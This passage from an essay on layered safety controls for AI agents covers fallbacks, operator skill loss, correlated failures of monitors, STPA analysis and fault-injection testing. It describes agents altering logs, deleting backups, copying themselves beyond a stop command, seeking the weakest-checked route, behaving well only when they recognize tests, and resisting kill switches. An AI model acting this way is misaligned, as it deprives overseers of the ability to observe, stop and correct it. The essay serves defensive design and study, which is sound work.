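Now suppose it spends a tenth of the budget on a fallback that is a tenth as complex, and the rest on the main program. The fallback has a 90% chance of working and the main program 89%, so the chance that at least one works is about 99%. This assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch between them always works. The formula was also chosen for convenience, not derived from measurements, but it shows why a simple fallback is a good use of a limited budget.

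The fallback does less than the system it replaces. If a car's power steering fails, a mechanical backup lets the driver keep steering, but with more effort. Revoking the cloud agent's key stops its useful work as well as the harm.

Operators may also pass over a blunt tool for a more precise one that they understand less well. Knight's router handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have stopped legitimate orders too. This may have been partly why staff tried to repair it while it was running. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

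A company can often make a blunt tool less disruptive. If the cloud agent has separate keys for deleting data and keeping servers running, an engineer can revoke the deletion key without taking the website offline.

### Operators who rarely intervene

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes the human operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including emergencies. But people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may handle the plant like a beginner when a fault demands more skill than usual.

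Operators also need to know what the system is doing when they intervene. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Later studies of pilots support part of this. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This suggests that an engineer who hasn't handled an incident for a year would remember how to revoke a key but might struggle to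 work out which one to revoke.

Practice helps, but much depends on the kind of training. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues found that pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they were in regular training, but less appropriately and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues compared two groups of ten pilots and found that the group trained with varied, unpredictable scenarios coped better with a new problem.

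These results fit Bainbridge's advice to teach operators general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Colyer's *Ironies of automation* (2020) names two modern forms of practice for software. In chaos experiments, engineers deliberately break part of a system, and on game days they rehearse an incident. To practise for the cloud account case, a colleague could start a harmless runaway agent without telling the engineer on duty which key it was using.

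Drills carry their own risks. After a weekend recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The studies of pilots are small, and pilots have standard equipment and regular training. AI operators' tools change much more often, so a drill from last year may teach the wrong procedure. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review of Bainbridge's paper, describes the problem in its subtitle as "still unresolved after all these years".

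### The button at Davis station

People may fail to use even a tool that anyone can understand. In February 2026, a man was fatally injured on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, when his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked stop button, but it went unused. According to Perez, two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about 20 minutes.

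It's unclear why no rider pressed the button. The riders may not have noticed the button, realized he was in danger, or known whether somebody else was dealing with the emergency. Perez cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts, so this kind of inaction isn't typical, although a conflict is a different kind of emergency.

Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death* reports that the transit authority's later campaign used station screens to show riders where the buttons are. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note the buttons' positions as they approach.

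Knight's 97 emails went to a group of employees, none of whom acted before the market opened. A company running agents should send each kind of alert to a named person and tell that person in advance which signals require stopping the agents.

### Automatic and human stops

Bainbridge would choose between automatic and human stops mainly by how quickly the process can fail. If stopping is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can safely run for several more minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

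Knight needed an automatic stop. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in the first second, before anyone could have read the total.

An automatic stop may also act when nothing is wrong. The account held positions from several sources, so a strict limit might have halted trading on ordinary days. Operators may respond to such interruptions, or to boredom, by switching the automation off. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to prevent this. It's therefore better to trigger the stop on something that never happens in normal operation. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the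 orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the router when it bought more shares than a customer had ordered, which it should never do.

People are better than automatic stops at judging unclear cases, such as whether a sudden rise in deletions is an attack or a planned cleanup, and they can explain their decisions afterwards. But an employee who expects blame for a needless stop may wait too long, and an automatic stop doesn't have that problem.

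Someone still has to be responsible for how the automatic stop is set up. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, and requires the chief executive to certify those controls every year. This puts responsibility on someone with time to think and authority to spend money, rather than on whoever is on duty. It works only if the certification is more than a formality. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certification that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

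### AI tools for supervising AI

Simple tools and well-trained people may not be enough when agents produce more than anyone can read. Anthropic needed Claude to search 481 million transcripts, and an operator may need similar help to find a harmful script among thousands. But Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, a person can't judge whether those decisions are right.

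People often can't check decisions they couldn't have made themselves, but they can check some other results they couldn't have produced. The Illinois slides give the example of a programmer who knows a slow sorting method well and is unsure of a fast one. The programmer can run the fast one, check the result, and use the slow one if the result is wrong. Checking is easy because a short program can confirm that the list is in order and contains the same items as before.

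An engineer can check some of an AI assistant's claims in the same way. If the assistant reports that a script is copying the customer database with a particular key, the engineer can confirm this in the provider's log before revoking the key. But the engineer has no quick way to check a claim that nothing else is wrong.

Claims of the second kind deserve trust only if the assistant has a good record on similar cases. The company can plant known faults and count how many the assistant misses. Some should be unlike the faults its developers used, since Fan and colleagues' monitor did worse on new concepts. The company also needs evidence that the assistant doesn't share the flaws of the model it supervises.

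The company can limit the damage from mistakes by letting the assistant pause an agent but not restore its access. A needless pause can still do harm if the agent was doing an essential job, so the fallback for that job has to be ready.

Operators should also practice without the assistant. Bainbridge warns that people used to computer displays may struggle if the displays fail in an emergency, and mentions a suggestion to show the most important readings on directly wired instruments. For the cloud account, engineers could store instructions for manually revoking each key where neither the agent nor the assistant can change them.

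## Do the controls fail independently of one another?

Controls on an AI system often fail together because they share people, software, credentials and sometimes the same trained model. A company that ignores this will overestimate how much protection its controls provide together. In published tests, language models used as checkers made many of the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In one study, fixed rules combined much better with a language model than language models did with each other, though the study did not test attacks adapted to get past both.

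### The arithmetic of defense in depth

Defense in depth means using several protections against the same harm, so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, all of them fail 10% of the time, which is worse than the single technique.

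Suppose the cloud agent tries to email customer records to a stranger, and a gate, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of such attempts. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1% of attempts. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have one shared cause, such as a label that wrongly marks the records as public. That cause defeats all three layers in 1% of attempts, and each layer fails for reasons of its own in another 9%. The chance that all three fail is

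0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. Adding seven more layers of the same kind would lower it only to 1.0%, whereas halving the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6%.

K. N. Fleming introduced this method, the beta-factor model, in 1975. Beta, 0.1 in the example, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 that gives beta values of 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and shutdown devices. They also report criticism that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary. It was written for industrial equipment, so its values may not suit AI monitors.

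The model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, although a real one might disable only two of three. Fleming designed it for identical components, but a gate and a human reviewer work differently. It also treats failures as random, while an attacker can look for them.

The timing of tests can also link failures. Suppose the company has two stops, tests each once a year, and estimates that each has a 5% chance of failing when needed. Multiplying the two chances gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. If engineers test both on the same day, the correct figure is 0.33%, because hidden faults are most likely in both stops just before the next test. Testing them six months apart lowers it to about 0.21%. With same-day tests and a beta of 0.1, the figure rises to 0.77%, and failures from a shared cause account for almost two thirds of it.

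### How the controls depend on each other

| Control | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | People who configure it correctly | An engineer gives the agent an administrator's key |
| Soft constraint | Tests that show how the model behaves in real use | The model behaves better when it suspects a test |
| Monitoring | Logs the agent can't alter | The agent deletes the relevant entries |
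| Stop | An alert from monitoring, and a switch the agent can't reach | Nobody knows that a stop is necessary |
| Rollback | Protected backups, and logs that show when the damage began | Engineers find no backup, or restore a damaged one |

Some of these dependencies are circular. People need accurate logs to check that the hard limits are working, and a hard limit has to protect the logs. If an engineer gives the agent an administrator's key by mistake, the agent may be able to edit the logs, delete the backups and disable the stop. In the PocketOS incident, one key let an agent delete both a database and its backups.

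The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, lists four things any controller needs: a way to observe, an understanding of what it observes, a way to decide and a way to act. An agent that copied itself to somebody else's server could deprive its operators of the first and last at once, because its actions wouldn't appear in their logs and their stop command wouldn't reach it.

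A company can look for such links by listing everything each control needs, including passwords, servers, suppliers and people, and checking for entries that appear more than once. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. If a faulty update disables two monitors, the update is the root cause and their shared software is the coupling factor. Testing updates more carefully would prevent failures of a single monitor as well as joint failures. Running different software on each monitor would help against faults the tests missed.

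### Common causes in AI systems

A monitor built from the same model as the agent may accept the same bad arguments. If the agent wrongly concludes that a real company is part of a simulation, the monitor may accept its reasoning. Models from different companies can also share errors, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three techniques that fit easily into current training are learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early to fake good behavior, so a developer who uses all three shouldn't count them as independent layers. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

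An agent can also look for the route with the weakest check. Defense in depth works only if a harmful action has to pass every layer. Suppose the cloud agent can delete customer data directly, through the nightly cleanup job, or through a customer support tool, and a different check guards each route. If the checks miss 0.1%, 1% and 30% of harmful requests respectively, an agent that looks for the easiest route has to get past only the check that misses 30%. In the Hugging Face incident, a single package service gave agents both a way to exchange messages and a route to the internet.

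A deadline can weaken every layer in the same week. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of harmful actions in an ordinary week, but 55% in the week before a launch, when engineers loosen the gate, make the monitor less sensitive and rush their reviews. If one week in ten is a launch week, each layer misses 10% on average. Even if the layers fail independently within any given week, the chance that all three miss an action is

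0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7%. Almost all of these failures happen in launch weeks, so a company that runs its tests in quiet weeks would miss the problem.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a second model checking the first may catch a smaller share of them.

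Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

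Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth, using the formula

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. However many judges the panel adds at that correlation, n can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when Kohli expected fewer than one if they judged independently. But the task was to decide how two sentences relate, and "wrong" meant disagreeing with most of 100 people. Some of the items were ambiguous, so not all of these disagreements were clear mistakes.

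Checking the layers in pairs can also miss a shared weakness. Suppose three monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and each pair has ten misses in common, as independence would predict. If every pair has the same ten in common, 1% of attacks get past all three monitors, but if each pair shares a different ten, none do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 language models all failed on the same 5.2% of math questions, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

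Choosing a monitor from a different developer may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 10%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. The researchers observed that drop in correlation when they paired models from different families and used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations. Joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A different model can make up for its lower correlation by being less accurate.

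In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a test much closer to the work of an action gate. It used 1,119 agent actions, including 560 that a gate should block. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and a language model missed 10.5%. The share that both missed was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. For two language models that each missed 10.5%, the share that both missed was 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if they failed independently.

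Improving one layer's score didn't necessarily improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed.

Yang's results are a good reason to combine different kinds of check, but they don't establish that rules and models fail independently. The statistical tests for that were inconclusive, and no attacker adapted to the checks. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set they weren't designed for. At that rate, the rules would let through about half of the harmful actions the models missed, even if the two failed independently.

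People may add more independent judgment than another model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three models, and it puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But if a reviewer sees the monitor's verdict first, automation bias may remove some of that independence.

### Analyzing a stop command with STPA

Controls can also combine to cause harm even when each works as designed. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why a controller might take them.

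Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. For an order to revoke the cloud agent's key, they could look like this:

- Nobody gives the order when it is needed. The agent is copying customer records, but it has altered the log that would have triggered an alert.
- Somebody gives the order when it causes harm. The agent was deleting old files to keep a disk from filling, and nothing takes over the job.
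- The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence. An engineer revokes the key before starting a fallback program that needs the same key.
- The order ends too soon or lasts too long. An engineer restores the key after ten minutes, while a script that the agent started is still copying records.

Each case suggests a requirement, such as giving the fallback its own key. The problem of a shared key would be easy to miss if revocation and the fallback program were tested separately, since both could pass.

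Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors, and found that it can reveal causes that less structured methods miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a broader example, a requirement that the system detect when a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. One new model could outgrow several controls at once, which matters if the current risk is low mainly because models' abilities are limited, as METR concluded about Anthropic's models.

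The December 2025 study *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* used STPA to examine a simple case of people controlling a system that contains AI. In its kill-switch example, an AI with its own goals obeys only when obeying suits those goals, so it may not stop or may not stay stopped. Other causes involve the people in charge, who may depend on the AI too much to switch it off, react too slowly, or relax safeguards after going without incidents only by luck. They may also trust a model that behaved well only because it recognized its tests.

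The most important finding about independence is that the AI can affect every other part of the arrangement. By hiding what it does, it can distort the operators' information and their understanding of the system, and therefore their decisions. It could also interfere with the check on who gives orders, so that the system treats a real operator as an impostor.

The study identifies possible causes but doesn't estimate how common they are, so its list is better for designing tests than for calculating risk. It also leaves out systems with several interacting agents and doesn't compare STPA with other methods.

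### Testing for joint failure

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest still prevents harm. On a copy of the cloud account, they could turn off the log and have a test program attempt a forbidden action. If the monitor treats the missing log as no activity, the agent should not run until they have fixed the monitor. Ten components can fail in 45 different pairs and 120 sets of three, so engineers should start with components that several controls share.

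Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021, shows why combinations of failures matter. During maintenance, a command disconnected the company's data centers from one another. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug. The outage then disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to repair it, and their emergency network was down too. Facebook had run drills for losing an entire region, but never for losing the network that connected its data centers.

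A halt drill can include similar faults, such as losing the usual dashboard and sign-in service. If the monitor refers the case to a reviewer who isn't on duty, that should count as a miss. Five conclusions in Yang's study depended on whether a referral counted as a catch.

Engineers can measure how the layers' misses overlap by sending the same planted actions to every layer. Each layer has to judge every action, including those that another layer has already blocked. Suppose 300 planted actions produce no joint failure. If the true rate of joint failure were 1.1%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 actions without a joint failure.

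Engineers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If two monitors each accept both the claim that a script deletes customer data and the claim that it leaves all the data intact, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses shared errors when both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one.

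A safety case combines such results into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the cloud account, the main claim might be that the agent has less than a 1% chance of leaking customer records in a year, supported by evidence about the gate, the monitor and the stop. If the company multiplies the failure rates of these controls, it also needs evidence that they don't fail for the same reasons, such as the list of what each one depends on and the results of the joint tests.

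A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A company can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the team to look for flaws in the argument.

### When the agent recognizes the test

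A revoked key stops working whether or not the agent suspects a test, but the agent's good behavior may depend on that suspicion. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks a rule in 20% of the cases it believes are real work. It would break a rule in 2% of tests, but could do so in 20% of real cases.

Recognizing tests can also cause controls to fail together. If a planted attack looks artificial to both the agent and a monitor built from the same model, both may handle it better than a real one. Against real attacks, they would then fail more often, and more often at the same time, than the tests suggested.

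Engineers can avoid relying on the agent's honesty by instructing a model to attack the system and measuring how often it gets past the other controls. This works even if the model can detect that it is in a test, as long as it tries as hard as it can. If it holds back, the controls will look stronger than they are, so engineers should also use skilled human attackers.

A failed test can be hard to interpret too, since an agent may break a rule only because it thinks nobody real is affected. That shouldn't reassure the company much, because Mythos 5 believed the same thing in the UK AISI incident, when the targets were real.
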